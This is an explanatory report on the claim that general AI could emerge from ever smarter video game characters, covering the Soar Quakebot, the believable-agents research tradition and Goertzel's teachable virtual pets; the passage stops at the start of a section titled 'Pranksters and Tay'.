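# Could general AI have come from the games market, through ever smarter game characters?

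## What does the claim say?

For several decades, some AI researchers, entrepreneurs and forecasters have held that video game characters might lead to general AI, a system that can handle a wide range of unfamiliar problems about as well as a person. The idea is that players want smarter characters, so studios compete to supply them. Sales from each improvement pay for the next, until the characters can do whatever a person can.

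The claim is that game studios, trying only to sell each new game, could have turned simple characters into general AI through many small, profitable improvements. This supposed route is the incremental path. For example, a shopkeeper in the first game of a role-playing series shows a price list and repeats three lines of dialogue. In the second game, it greets the player by name and mentions the axe it sold them last time. A later version haggles, and the next hears gossip that the player robs shops and puts the good swords out of reach. Several sequels on, the shopkeeper can follow any remark a customer makes, learn a new trade when the village mine closes, and help the player with a real tax return.

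### Characters, bots and game AI

A non-player character, or NPC, is a game character controlled by the program rather than by a person. The term comes from tabletop games such as *Dungeons & Dragons*, where a referee speaks for every character that no player has taken on. In video games, NPCs may be allies, bystanders, traders or enemies, and their abilities vary widely. Shopkeepers have usually been among the least capable. In *Human-level AI's Killer Application*, Laird and van Lent (2000) described such supporting characters as giving canned responses to menu choices or keywords, but also thought these characters held the most promise for human-level AI.

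A game bot is a program that controls an opponent, a teammate or some other character. The terms "bot" and "game character" overlap, and IEEE Spectrum's *Bots Get Smart* uses "bots" for computer-generated characters in general. People tend to say "bot" when the program fills a place that a human player could have taken, such as on the other team in a shooting game. The word can also mean software that players secretly run to collect gold while they sleep, but the argument is not about that kind of bot.

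Game AI is the set of techniques that studios use to make characters behave suitably for play, whether or not those techniques involve learning or reasoning. According to Yannakakis's *Game AI revisited*, the work traditionally ranged from navigation and finding a path across the map to decision making. Researchers sometimes use the term for the whole academic study of AI and games, but the narrower sense is more useful for the claim about characters.

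Game AI has a different purpose from the AI that universities teach. A common academic definition describes an agent that perceives its surroundings and acts to maximise its chances of success. Dill (2013), in *What is Game AI?*, contrasts this with the film animator's "illusion of life". Wile E. Coyote often does the opposite of what would maximise his chances, yet audiences believe in him. Dill argues that a game character exists to help create a particular experience for the player, and that the right technique is whichever one produces that experience.

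Dill's best example is the computer opponent in the scenarios of the original *Warcraft*, a 1994 strategy game in which each side gathers resources and raises an army. The program gathered no resources. It waited a fixed time, then kept creating attacking units just beyond the edge of what the player could see until the player's defences had nearly collapsed. Then it stopped, so that the player could defeat the remaining units and win. This opponent was hopeless as an agent trying to succeed, since it gave up every victory within its reach, but it worked as game AI because it gave players of any skill a desperate battle that they could win.

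A designer can do this because the designer also makes the world. Togelius (2011) repeats a point from a blog post by Luke Dicken that game AI, unlike the AI that runs a robot, may cheat if cheating makes the game better. In *A Panorama of Artificial and Computational Intelligence in Games*, Yannakakis and Togelius describe the resulting split between academic researchers, who want general solutions to deep problems, and commercial developers, who want something that works well enough and looks good to the player in one particular context. They add that in extreme cases, developers privately call the academic work "useless" and academics call the commercial work "trivial".

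"Smarter" can mean two things in this claim. A character can become more able, so that it solves problems it could not solve before, or more believable, so that it seems more alive or human to a player, whatever produces that impression. A shopkeeper who starts to sigh when business is slow becomes more believable, though its abilities may not have changed.

### Narrow and general AI

A narrow AI system is good at one kind of task but cannot transfer that skill to others. It can still be highly capable at its task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which one well-known scheme labels "Virtuoso Narrow AI". A narrow system can also be complex. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classes self-driving cars as narrow.

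A practical test of whether a system is narrow is to change its situation slightly and see whether people have to adapt it. Goertzel (2023) observes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that a narrow system generally needs some human reprogramming or reconfiguration before it performs as well as it did before the change. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) uses the same idea to define narrowness by how much of the adapting is done by the system's makers rather than the system itself. Narrowness is then a matter of degree, and a system that needs a hundred human interventions per deployment is narrower than one that needs ten.

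The test fits game characters well. Some simple shooter bots navigate by waypoints that a developer has prepared for each map, and they cannot play a map without them. The test also applies to a shopkeeper moved from a medieval village to a space station. The shopkeeper is narrow if writers must supply every new line and programmers every new rule of trade, and less narrow if it works out the new currency, stock and manners by itself. One could roughly track progress along the incremental path by counting the tasks the studio's staff still have to do for the shopkeeper between one sequel and the next.

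The other end of the claim is general AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). It has no single agreed definition, but recent ones compare AI with people. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose testing a system on each faculty and comparing it with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They consider a system below the human median on even one faculty to have a significant weakness. For example, a game shopkeeper that haggled better than any human merchant might score very highly on social cognition but still fail on learning.

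Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it can accomplish and leave open how it does so. That makes the line between real and apparent intelligence less sharp than the *Warcraft* example suggests. By their standard, an illusion of intelligence that held up under every test of every faculty would be general AI. The illusion in a game is easier to sustain because it has to hold up only for the actions the studio lets players take.

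"General-purpose AI" is a looser term than general AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for any model or system that can perform a variety of tasks, including models that predict the structures of many classes of molecules. A system can therefore be general-purpose and still fall short of a person in important ways.

### Three claims that often travel together

People who connect games with general AI may mean any of three things:

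- (a) The characters themselves grow into general AI.
- (b) The games business pays for the research that produces general AI.
- (c) Games are a good place to train and test general AI.

This section is about (a), the shopkeeper's career. It implies a version of (b), because on the incremental path game sales fund the work. But (b) does not imply (a). A studio could earn a fortune from beautiful graphics and spend it on a laboratory whose work never appeared in any game. Then (b) would be true even though the shopkeepers in the studio's games never got any smarter.

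Claim (c) does not depend on paying players. Yannakakis and Togelius describe a test environment for AI that runs on emulated games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s, and it is useful to researchers whether or not the games still sell. They also argue that a meaningful test of general intelligence would need many games, because a program tuned to a single one is unlikely to generalise well. Google DeepMind (2024) called video games "a key proving ground" for AI when it introduced SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in ordinary language inside a range of commercial games. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the successor, SIMA 2, as a significant step towards AGI. But SIMA is a research agent that plays by looking at the screen, as a person might, and it was not developed by selling a series of improved game characters. Its progress is therefore evidence for (c) but little evidence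 for or against (a).

The other two claims also matter, because defenders of the games route fall back on them when (a) is challenged. An article in the magazine Prospect does this. It concedes that game characters of the 1990s "merely looked smart", each shifting from one preprogrammed state to another, but says that real advances in AI came out of that decade of games anyway. That may well be right, but the concession gives up (a) for the characters of that period, and the point about advances in AI concerns (b) or (c). IEEE Spectrum mentions the hope that research on game characters will create spin-offs in many other spheres. This is also closer to (b), because general AI could then appear far from the games market.

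### Five conditions for the incremental path

For (a) to come true, five conditions must all hold. The list is this report's reconstruction, and people who have argued for the claim are not committed to its wording.

1. Players pay for smarter characters.
2. That demand lasts up to human-level ability.
3. Every intermediate step pays for itself.
4. The improvements add up to general ability and not to a collection of tricks.
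5. No other route arrives first.

For the claim to hold, players must not only like smarter characters but also buy more copies, or accept a higher price, because of what the characters can do. The studio must also gain more this way than it would by spending the same money on scenery or another ten hours of story. Finally, players must be paying for ability. If they are paying for believability, and a studio can achieve that more cheaply without making characters smarter, then their spending does not move characters toward general AI.

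Demand could also run out before game characters reached human-level thought. Players may want nothing more from a game's shopkeeper than good haggling and a memory for its customers. They would then not pay for the further abilities needed to reach human-level thought, even though they had paid for every improvement up to that point.

Requiring every step to pay for itself makes the path incremental. It rules out a long stretch in which characters cost more each year and earn nothing extra. A rich studio could cover the loss on one sequel from its other income, but then something besides the demand for smarter characters has paid for that step, and (a) has begun to turn into (b).

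Commercial demand for smarter characters does not guarantee that the improvements will add up to general intelligence. A studio might give its shopkeeper one module for haggling, another for gossip and a third for navigation, and end up with a hundred modules and no general ability. This outcome would be likely if Goertzel's "core AGI hypothesis" is right. It holds that building intelligence with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise differs in kind from building narrower intelligence. Other researchers treat generality as a scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rejected a binary choice between narrow and general and proposed five levels. A scale makes the incremental path more plausible, but a better shopkeeper would not necessarily be higher on it.

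The condition about other routes is that none of them leads to general AI before game characters do. The obvious candidate is large language models, neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, since many of today's general-purpose AI systems are built on them. If another route led to general AI first, then general AI did not come from game characters, but it might have done so given another few decades. More time would not have helped if the claim failed because players never wanted smarter characters.

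Claim (a) requires all five conditions to hold, so moderate doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the claim. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition has a four in five chance of holding, given that the ones above it on the list hold. The chance that all five hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three. A critic needs to show only that one condition fails.

Even if everything else holds, one step that fails to pay for itself could stop progress. A studio might sell four games with steadily better shopkeepers, then spend ten million dollars on a shopkeeper for the fifth that understands free-form speech. It works most of the time, but occasionally it promises a sword the shop doesn't stock or reveals who committed the murder at the center of the plot. Players complain, the new shopkeeper brings in two million dollars of extra sales, and the studio goes back to a menu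 for the sixth game. Players would gladly pay for a seventh version that could talk all day without a blunder, and the engineers know how to get there from the fifth. But they would first have to build a sixth version that nobody will fund, and rival studios, looking at the same figures, keep their menus too.

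## Why did AI researchers expect games to need human-level characters?

John Laird and Michael van Lent wanted to build human-level AI, and they thought most of their field had stopped trying. They wrote in 2000 that AI research had split over thirty years into more and more specialised areas. Success in these areas made it easy to ignore how little progress anyone had made toward a machine with the whole range of human abilities. They took their models for such a machine from film and television, including HAL from *2001* and Data from *Star Trek*, who can plan, talk, learn and use common sense in real time.

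Laird and van Lent blamed the neglect of human-level AI on a lack of customers. Hardly any application of AI needs the whole range of human abilities. A haulage company that wants a delivery schedule can buy a scheduling program, which is more rigid than a human dispatcher but costs far less than an artificial dispatcher with common sense would. Researchers therefore work on scheduling, but Laird and van Lent doubted that such programs were the right building blocks for general intelligence.

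AI researchers expected interactive games to need human-level AI because these games put the player in a virtual world among characters who ought to act like people, which includes walking, fighting, talking and remembering. They also expected to be able to build it gradually in these worlds, in characters that already had to combine several abilities. Laird and van Lent called games the "killer application" for human-level AI, meaning the use that would make the technology worth developing. In a 2000 article, they wrote that games "will soon need" it, and they published a longer version in *AI Magazine* in June 2001.

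The researchers excluded chess and Go from this claim because those games use only a few human abilities, such as search. They also accepted that hunting and fishing games need AI only as smart as a deer or a fish.

Their proposal differs from the incremental path in that they wanted academics to do much of the research and get a step ahead of the studios. But they expected competition to push the studios in the same direction, and they liked games partly because no one would have to attempt a "Manhattan Project" to build human-level intelligence all at once.

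### From simulated pilots to games

Laird and van Lent came to games from work on military training. Preparing four pilots for an attack mission can require more than twenty aircraft plus air controllers, and the military had no facility with even twenty crewed simulators. From 1991 the Michigan researchers worked with groups at the University of Southern California and Carnegie Mellon on programs that could fly the other aircraft. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) describes the result, TacAir-Soar, which carried out complex plans in real time, communicated with people and other simulated aircraft, and accepted new orders in flight. It flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in a continuous 48-hour exercise in 1997.

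TacAir-Soar shows that a customer can want integrated, human-like behaviour and pay for it. However, the military wanted realism for training. If a simulated enemy has habits that no real pilot has, trainees learn to exploit them and come away worse prepared. Game players don't have this reason to want realism, and may be quite happy with an unrealistic enemy that is fun to shoot down.

Laird and van Lent started looking for another application in late 1997 because it was hard to do research in military simulation. Newcomers had to spend heavily on simulation software and learn a lot of doctrine and tactics, and much of the funding went to building and deploying systems. A computer game cost $49.95, ran reliably and sometimes came with an interface that let an outside program control a character. Experts on the games were easy to find. Researchers could also avoid most of the problems that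 cameras and motors cause in robotics.

They gave other AI researchers six reasons to take the games industry seriously:

1. Developers were starting to recognise a need for human-level AI, as artificial characters took on larger roles and promised new genres.
2. Studios competed fiercely on technology and already marketed many games on the quality of their AI. Most games took nine months to two years to develop, so advances spread quickly.
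3. Developers kept up with new technology, and "AI programmer" was already a common job title.
4. People spent more money on computer games than on movies.
5. Cheap computing power was coming. New graphics cards and consoles were taking graphics work off the main processor, and dedicated AI processors might appear in consoles within five years.
6. Studios needed academic help, because their techniques gave an illusion of human-like behaviour only in very limited situations and would not scale up.

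Most of this list shows that the industry could adopt better AI quickly if it wanted to. The evidence that it needed *human-level* AI is weaker. Laird and van Lent's best sign of demand was that players were moving to networked games, which they blamed on the failings of computer characters. But networked games also reduce the need for AI, since they supply human-level opponents without it. Laird and van Lent answered that AI could offer the same experience offline, and could fill online worlds with characters who were always there. That argument is strongest for jobs that no paying player would want, such as standing behind a shop counter all day.

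They wrote that the field lacked significant research funding, though some military money was reaching it and a few of the biggest game companies had opened research centres that included AI. They hoped more funding would come as developers discovered that they needed help. In the meantime, they thought undergraduates, game developers and players could do much of the work. They also warned that a game company could not afford more than about one person-year of work on a game's AI. This is a serious problem for the incremental path, because the industry that was supposed to need human-level AI would put so little work into it.

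### What the characters would have to do

The roles Laird and van Lent listed call for very different amounts of intelligence. Enemies in early games mostly ran straight at the player. A human-like enemy would have to plan, find its way around and adapt to its opponent's tactics. It should also see no better in the dark than a person, because players complain about enemies that cheat. A partner would need similar skills and would also have to cooperate. Existing partners obeyed a few fixed commands, such as "follow me", but a good one might have to understand speech and work out what the player was trying to do.

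A strategic opponent, such as a rival general or football coach, has to allocate resources and guess the other side's plan. Existing opponents often relied on extra units or hidden information, and players still beat them easily after finding their weaknesses. Laird and van Lent also imagined story directors that would adjust the plot to the player's actions, and sports commentators that would recognise and describe tactics. The individual soldiers in a strategy game need much less intelligence. They should follow orders but have the sense not to march past an enemy tank, and each has to use little computing power because a game may run hundreds of them at once.

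Laird and van Lent were most interested in support characters such as shopkeepers, because these characters play ordinary people and so need a wide range of human abilities, from language to teamwork. The other roles mostly need only some of those abilities, since a commentator doesn't have to walk around and a rival general doesn't have to make small talk. A studio can therefore use a specialised program for each of those roles.

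### The Soar Quakebot

The Michigan group tested its ideas in *Quake II*, a shooting game. In the game's "death match" form, players run through rooms and hallways, collect weapons and health, and race to a set number of kills. Laird's *It Knows What You're Going To Do* describes the group's computer-controlled player, the Soar Quakebot. Laird tried to give the bot roughly the information that a human player has. It detects unobstructed objects in a cone in front of it and nearby sounds, along with its own health, position and weapons. It cannot detect a wall as a single object, because the game's walls are made of many polygons, so it explores each level, measures distances to the surfaces around it and builds its own map.

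The bot runs on Soar, a general system for making decisions that Laird had helped to create in the 1980s. Its knowledge of the game consists of if-then rules, 715 of them in the version without anticipation. The rules choose among 100 "operators", which range from broad goals such as attacking to simple actions such as turning. Soar goes through the following cycle 30 to 50 times a second:

1. It updates the information from the bot's senses.
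2. Every rule whose conditions match takes effect. Some rules add descriptions, such as "health is low", while others propose operators or rank the proposals.
3. A fixed procedure picks the best operator.
4. More rules carry out that operator, and any commands to move, turn or shoot go to the game.

When an operator is too broad to carry out directly, Soar breaks it into more specific ones. For example, "collect powerups" (useful items) leads to "get item". If the item is a shotgun in the same room, "get item" leads to "go to item", which leads to "face item" and then "move to item". The order is not scripted, so if the situation changes while the bot is heading for the shotgun, different rules match and another operator can take over.

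Game developers who saw the bot kept asking whether it could anticipate the player. Good human players do this all the time. Dennis Fong, a *Quake* champion, told *Newsweek* that he would fire a rocket at a doorway two seconds before his opponent came round the corner. A programmer could write a rule for that doorway, but a game would need a huge number of such rules. Laird instead had the bot predict what the enemy would do by working out what it would do itself in the enemy's situation.

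Suppose the bot detects a distant enemy facing away and heading north toward a room that contains a health item. The bot makes an internal copy of the situation as the enemy might perceive it, using the enemy's position, health, armour and weapon, and fills in the rest from its own map. It then applies its own rules to the copy. The simulated enemy goes down the hallway and picks up the health item. Because the room has only one exit, the simulated enemy comes back the same way. This takes four moves, and the bot is already in the room where the enemy will arrive, so it waits beside the door and shoots the real enemy in the back or side as it comes in.

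The bot needed 34 rules to make such a prediction, and they work on any level it can map. Soar can also store the result as a new rule, so the bot can make the same prediction immediately next time, but only for the same rooms.

The bot could map only flat levels made of rectangular rooms and hallways. It predicted every enemy's actions using its own tactics, with no model of individual opponents, and it gave up on a prediction when the simulated enemy had several equally good options. Laird had to specify in advance when prediction was worthwhile, because planning ahead in every situation would have meant considering far too many possible moves. Unlike bots that depend on prepared waypoints, the bot could handle a new level of the right shape without human help. But for a new game, people would have had to write new tactics and new rules about what each action does.

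Laird and Duchi, in *Creating Human-like Synthetic Characters with Multiple Skill Levels*, tested in 2001 which of the bot's abilities mattered. They made eleven versions by changing one setting of a reference bot at a time, and had each play a human expert for three minutes. Eight judges then rated videotapes of the play for humanness on a scale of 1 to 10, with three judges for each tape. The results for the three settings that made a notable difference to skill or humanness were:

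| Setting | Version | Bot's kills per kill by the expert | Humanness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 0.5 seconds | 0 | 4.3 |
| | 0.25 seconds | 0.23 | 2.6 |
| | 0.1 seconds | 0.625 | 6.3 |
| | 0.05 seconds | 0.71 | 5.6 |
| | As fast as possible | 0.93 | 5.0 |
| Aim | Poor | 0 | 6.7 |
| | Good | 0.56 | 6.7 |
| | Best | 0.93 | 5.0 |
| Tactics | Few | 1.0 | 3.25 |
| | Medium | 0.875 | 4.0 |
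| | Full | 0.9 | 5.0 |

Faster reactions and better aim took the bot from never scoring to nearly matching the expert, while extra tactics made no measurable difference to its results. This weakens the idea that better opponents need more intelligence, since a studio can change reaction time and aim by adjusting a couple of numbers. The judges tended to rate bots with more tactics as more human, but their ratings varied widely, and Laird and Duchi called the work essentially a pilot study. They also noted that even their simplest bot used a map, so it had more knowledge than many commercial bots.

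The five human players in the study received average humanness ratings between 6.83 and 8.25, and the best bots came close at 6.7. One of those bots aimed so poorly that it never killed the expert.

### The Alberta group's version

In 2008 Vadim Bulitko, Jonathan Schaeffer and Michael Buro of the University of Alberta repeated the argument in IEEE Spectrum. They compared existing bots to a badminton opponent who returns every serve the same way and never anticipates a smash. Adding randomness makes a bot less repetitive but not necessarily more intelligent, they wrote, and a better bot would learn about the player and adapt. They expected players' demand for such intelligence to keep growing, and thought academics would have to do much of the research because studios rarely had the time or money for it. They believed that making games more realistic would take researchers a long way toward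 general-purpose machine intelligence.

One of the group's programs, PaSSAGE, tracked what a player enjoyed and chose encounters to match from a library prepared by human writers, so a player who liked fighting got more fights. The group also analysed more than 50 hours of tournament play in the team shooter *Counter-Strike* to classify teams' opening moves. It developed strong poker programs and fast methods for finding a path across a large map. The poker work went into a commercial program, and the studio BioWare planned to use some of the pathfinding methods in *Dragon Age: Origins*.

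The pathfinder, poker player and story selector are good specialised solutions, the kind of work Laird and van Lent had complained about in the rest of AI. Bulitko, Schaeffer and Buro did not explain how these would add up to general intelligence. They also saw limited demand for skill in games, writing that a bot should give the player a good challenge but did not need to beat experts.

### Graphics, scaling and realism

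Laird and van Lent's forecast depended on when studios would run out of easier ways to impress buyers. They wrote in *AI Magazine* that the graphics race in action games "seems to have run its course" and that better AI was becoming the point of comparison. Their timing was badly wrong. Laird was still telling *The Economist* in 2006 that "We are topping out on the graphics", according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Electric Dreams, Part 1*. The PlayStation 3 went on sale six months later, and graphics still had a lot of room to improve. Graphics may level off eventually, in which case the forecast would be wrong only about timing. But a delay matters for the incremental path, because it gives other routes more time to reach general AI first.

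The researchers had a stronger case when they said that simple techniques would not scale up to human-like behaviour. Fong's doorway illustrates this, because nobody can write a separate rule for every doorway in every game. But a studio has this problem only if its game needs behaviour that broad. Laird nearly conceded this when he discussed how the Quakebot might adapt to individual players. The simplest method was to list some playing styles in advance and record which one the opponent seemed to follow, so the bot could never learn a style that was not on the list. This bothered Laird as a researcher, but he thought it "may be completely sufficient for computer games", and some football games had already used similar methods successfully.

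Laird and van Lent expected developers to model people more and more realistically, as they had done with light and physics. The comparison with graphics is also weak because players can see whether water looks like water, but can only guess whether a character is reasoning, and they guess badly. According to Rock Paper Shotgun, two developers of the shooter *Halo* told a conference in 2002 that testers found enemies more intelligent when the studio simply doubled the enemies' health. Laird and van Lent had listed "tougher hides" among the things that early studios used *instead of* intelligence, but the testers could not tell the difference. Extra health would not make a shopkeeper seem intelligent, though, because a shopkeeper has to answer customers' questions sensibly.

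### The believable-agents school

Joseph Bates and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon had been working since around 1990 on characters that only had to seem alive. Their Oz project aimed to let people take part in interactive dramas. *Broad Agents*, by Bates, Loyall and Reilly, argued that such a drama needs characters with a broad set of abilities, including goals, emotions, memory and some language, but that each ability can be shallow. The characters did not need to be especially smart, only to "not be clearly stupid or unreal". The researchers were relying on the "Eliza effect", in which people see understanding and emotion in a program as long as it does nothing to spoil the illusion, so a character that keeps quiet may seem wise. *Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Art* (Bates, 1993) described an early product, an animated world of creatures called Woggles that combined emotion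 with goals and quick reactions.

Mateas (1999), in *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*, contrasted the creation of believable characters with ordinary AI research. Bugs Bunny is believable without being realistic. AI researchers want objectively measurable competence and general principles, while character artists want a specific personality that works on an audience. "To what general problem is Mickey Mouse, or Don Quixote, a solution?" Mateas asked. If he was right, studios could improve their characters' personalities for decades without getting any closer to general AI. A contributor to the blog Grand Text Auto (2005) similarly doubted that modelling how humans do something and then applying the model would produce a believable character.

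Both camps complained that most researchers combined only a few abilities at a time. Bates and his colleagues did so in *Broad Agents*, which they wrote for a workshop that Laird organised. But the camps disagreed about depth. Laird and van Lent accepted that personality and broad, shallow characters were important, but replied that games were also a place to attempt complete, knowledge-rich AI with many deep abilities.

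This reply is a fair reason for researchers to work on games, but it gives much less support to the claim that games *need* human-level AI, because it does not show that players would pay more for depth than for a good façade. Laird and van Lent's better argument was that façades work only in limited situations. The Eliza effect lasts until the character does something stupid, and a shopkeeper who has to answer any question a player can think of cannot maintain the illusion by staying quiet. A studio in 2000 could avoid that problem by giving the player a menu of four questions.

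## Could players teach virtual pets until they became generally intelligent?

A menu of four questions works only where the studio controls what can happen in the game. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher behind the "core AGI hypothesis", looked for a market in places where nobody has that control. In Second Life, an online world that Linden Lab opened in 2003, people build, trade and argue through characters called avatars, and no designer sets them a goal. According to UgoTrade's *Artificial General Intelligence in Second Life* (2007), Goertzel told a conference in September 2007 that virtual worlds were the "golden path" to general AI.

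Half of Goertzel's argument was about demand. He thought ordinary games were narrow and required little flexibility from their characters. A castle guard has to patrol, fight and run away. A character that lives among avatars may have to cope with a wedding or a property dispute, and no specialised program can handle everything that people do. He argued that anyone who wanted to sell good characters in such a world would therefore eventually have to build general AI.

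The other half of Goertzel's argument was about labour. Laird and van Lent had warned that a game company could put only about one person-year of work into a game's AI. Goertzel proposed letting customers do the work. A company that released virtual pets or babies would also get a huge number of people to teach them for fun. On the incremental path, programmers improve the shopkeeper between sequels, but Goertzel's pets would improve while people played with them. That would make them less narrow than ordinary game bots, since the studio's staff would do less of the adapting.

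The labour half is more original, but the demand half has an obvious gap. People in a virtual world can put a character in any situation, but they may not expect it to cope. They don't expect a dog to have an opinion on a property dispute, for example. Goertzel planned to sell pets first, so his early customers would be paying for something far short of general AI, and he would still have to find out whether they wanted anything smarter.

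### The talking parrots

Goertzel's company, Novamente, intended to start with animals such as dogs and monkeys. Ward (2007), in *Online worlds to be AI incubators*, reported for BBC News that talking parrots would come next, followed by virtual babies that would belong to their owners for 18 years. The parrots were the important step, because they would learn language. Goertzel described the idea in a 2007 essay, *AI Meets the Metaverse*. It works roughly like this:

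1. A parrot perceives the objects and avatars around it and receives the words that people type. It can therefore connect what people say with what is happening.
2. The parrot says something, and the user's reaction serves as the reward. Suppose it wants to play and says "throw the ball". If the user throws the ball, the parrot becomes more likely to use those words again. If it says "tree throw red" and the user types "what?" or wanders off, it gets no reward.
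3. Each parrot has its own memories and habits, but all the parrots draw on one store of knowledge, which includes their English. A lesson from one user can improve millions of birds.
4. Parrots that talk better attract more users, who give more lessons, which improve the parrots' language further.

A virtual body would help the parrot because language is full of ambiguities that the surroundings can settle. "I saw the man with a telescope" might mean that the man was holding the telescope or that the speaker was looking through it, and a parrot that had watched the scene would know which. Goertzel also thought a body was important for helping an AI understand the world and its own place in it. "Typing stuff back and forth does not give the AI much to go on," he told the BBC. He preferred virtual bodies to robots because engineers had not yet solved the problems of getting a robot to move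 around and see.

The last step in the loop, the commercial one, has the same weakness as the shopkeeper who understands free-form speech. The loop runs only if people enjoy talking to the parrot while it is still bad at talking. Starting with dogs was a sensible way to avoid this problem, since people enjoy dogs that don't talk. But if a dog sells well without language, its maker has less reason to add it.

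### What the dogs learned

Novamente worked on its first pets with the Electric Sheep Company, which made content for virtual worlds. Digital Trends reported that the pets would have built-in goals, such as finding food, seeking new experiences, avoiding danger and winning their owners' affection. In March 2008, Novamente showed its dog at the First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence in Memphis. *Virtual pets that can learn* (2010), a blog's repost of a New Scientist article from that month, describes how an owner taught the dog to sit.

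The owner typed something like "I am going to teach you to sit", and then the owner's avatar sat down while the dog watched. The virtual world's software gave the dog the three-dimensional coordinates of everything nearby, so it could identify the avatar's legs by their geometry and match their movements to its own legs. The dog did not know which parts of the demonstration mattered, so it might lie down at first. It then tried variations and kept those that led the owner to say "good dog".

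The program searched through possible procedures for moving the dog's body. It used the owner's demonstration to estimate how good each procedure was, and the owner's praise or criticism to evaluate the ones it tried. This is clever because comparing a procedure with the demonstration takes only computing time, while every request for praise uses up some of the owner's patience. The owner could also correct the dog in the middle of an attempt.

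Goertzel said he had taught his virtual dogs to play fetch, dance a simple series of moves, and kick, dribble and fake a shot with a football. The dogs also looked for patterns in their experience. One could learn to touch its bowl when a person came into the room, because this made food more likely. Goertzel called this rudimentary communication by gesture, and hoped that language would develop from gestures as it does in children.

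The dog's language did not grow that way. In *A General Intelligence Oriented Architecture for Embodied Natural Language Processing*, Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues describe the later PetBrain, which controlled a virtual dog that understood and produced simple English. PetBrain used an existing grammar parser and a large set of handwritten rules. To answer a question, it turned the sentence into a logical description and looked for a match among its memories of what it had perceived. If it found the answer but could not put it into words, it replied, "I know the answer, but I don't know how to say it".

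The virtual body did help resolve ambiguity. If a user said "From here I can see a tree and a ball" and then "Grab it", a standard method for interpreting pronouns would choose the tree. The PetBrain knew that a dog cannot grab a tree, so it chose the ball. This supports Goertzel's point that perception can help an AI understand language. But Goertzel and colleagues called the handwritten rules a stopgap, and wrote that a powerful general AI would have to learn such rules from experience. The crowd of users was supposed to provide that experience, but the PetBrain did not yet learn its grammar from them.

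### A launch that kept moving

Novamente planned to present its teachable pet at a trade conference in October 2007 and release the pets in 2008. After the demonstration in Memphis, the release was still due later that year, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Virtual pets can learn just like babies* (2008). Novamente then donated much of its code to OpenCog, an open-source project for building general AI that Goertzel led. *OpenCog*, a web page from about March 2009, announced RexPets, similar dogs for the virtual world realXtend, with the first version due that year. Goertzel's résumé, *Goertzel CV May 2021*, still says that the PetBrain is "to be launched in an online children's game in April 2010".

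His forecasts for general AI slipped too, though more slowly. In 2006, he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", meaning a good outcome from machines far more intelligent than people. By August 2008 the talk had become IEET's *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008), and The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he was down to seven years. In *Transhumanisten Interview*, Goertzel (2011) said OpenCog was aiming for full human-level AI by 2023, if its funding rose steadily.

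These forecasts depended on money and effort, so a missed date does not by itself show that the technical plan was wrong. But the pets were supposed to bring in the money. Without a product that made money, the plan left open the problem that had led Laird and van Lent to games, which was who would fund research on general AI.

Novamente supported itself mainly by consulting. It had more than twenty contracts, including data mining for medical and marketing customers, language tools for US Army intelligence and brain simulation for a US intelligence research agency. The dogs it made for Electric Sheep were also contract work. Goertzel said in 2011 that his two companies had done a little product development "without dramatic success", and that he hoped to return to products with AI software for game studios. A Hong Kong government grant to Novamente and a local university paid for seven programmers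 to work on video game characters from 2010 to 2012.

By then, Goertzel had moved on from the dog, which he called limited, to a world of blocks like the one in *Minecraft*. In *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011), he explained that a character could build a ladder or a statue there without the developers having to animate sand or modelling clay. He would have preferred a virtual preschool but lacked the resources to develop one. He still hoped a partnership with a game company would earn money for research and connect the AI to millions of people who would teach it.

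The OpenCog project continued after that plan but moved away from it. Its software page lists a virtual dog that plays fetch among its past "side quests", along with work on robots, finance and genomics, and describes the core software as still active in 2024. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version that the project had redesigned from the ground up, still with the aim of building general AI.

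### Bored owners and a small world

Deb Roy, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, liked the philosophy behind the pets but worried that people would get tired of training them. Novamente replied that the shared store of knowledge would make teaching quicker, because once one dog had learned a trick, the others could learn it much more easily. However, if much of the fun of a pet is teaching it, a dog that already knows every popular trick may be less fun to own. The lessons left to teach would also be the obscure or difficult ones, for which the company most needed patient teachers.

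Steve Grand, who created the game *Creatures* in the 1990s, applauded Novamente's approach but doubted that a virtual world was rich enough for general intelligence. He asked people to imagine how intelligent they would be if, from birth, they had sensed only what an inhabitant of Second Life can sense. He compared learning there to "trying to paint a picture while looking through a drinking straw". A child who plays with a real ball feels its weight, hears it bounce and watches it roll under the sofa, while Novamente's virtual dog mostly received coordinates.

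Goertzel partly agreed. He told UgoTrade that virtual worlds had too little physics, chemistry and biology for experiments in evolving artificial life. But he thought their social side was strong, and that this mattered more for general AI. By early 2009, he was drafting a specification for a richer virtual world in which a humanlike mind could develop. The PetBrain paper called it "non-obvious" whether existing virtual worlds were rich enough. Novamente had also begun using the software to control a small humanoid robot. These precautions were reasonable, but they weakened the commercial case, because a world with realistic liquids and fabrics costs more to build and a robot doesn't have a crowd of players.

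### Pranksters and Tay

Goertzel also expected some users to teach the parrots ridiculous or obscene things, but he thought this would have little lasting effect. He argued that even pranksters would have more fun with a parrot that could communicate well.

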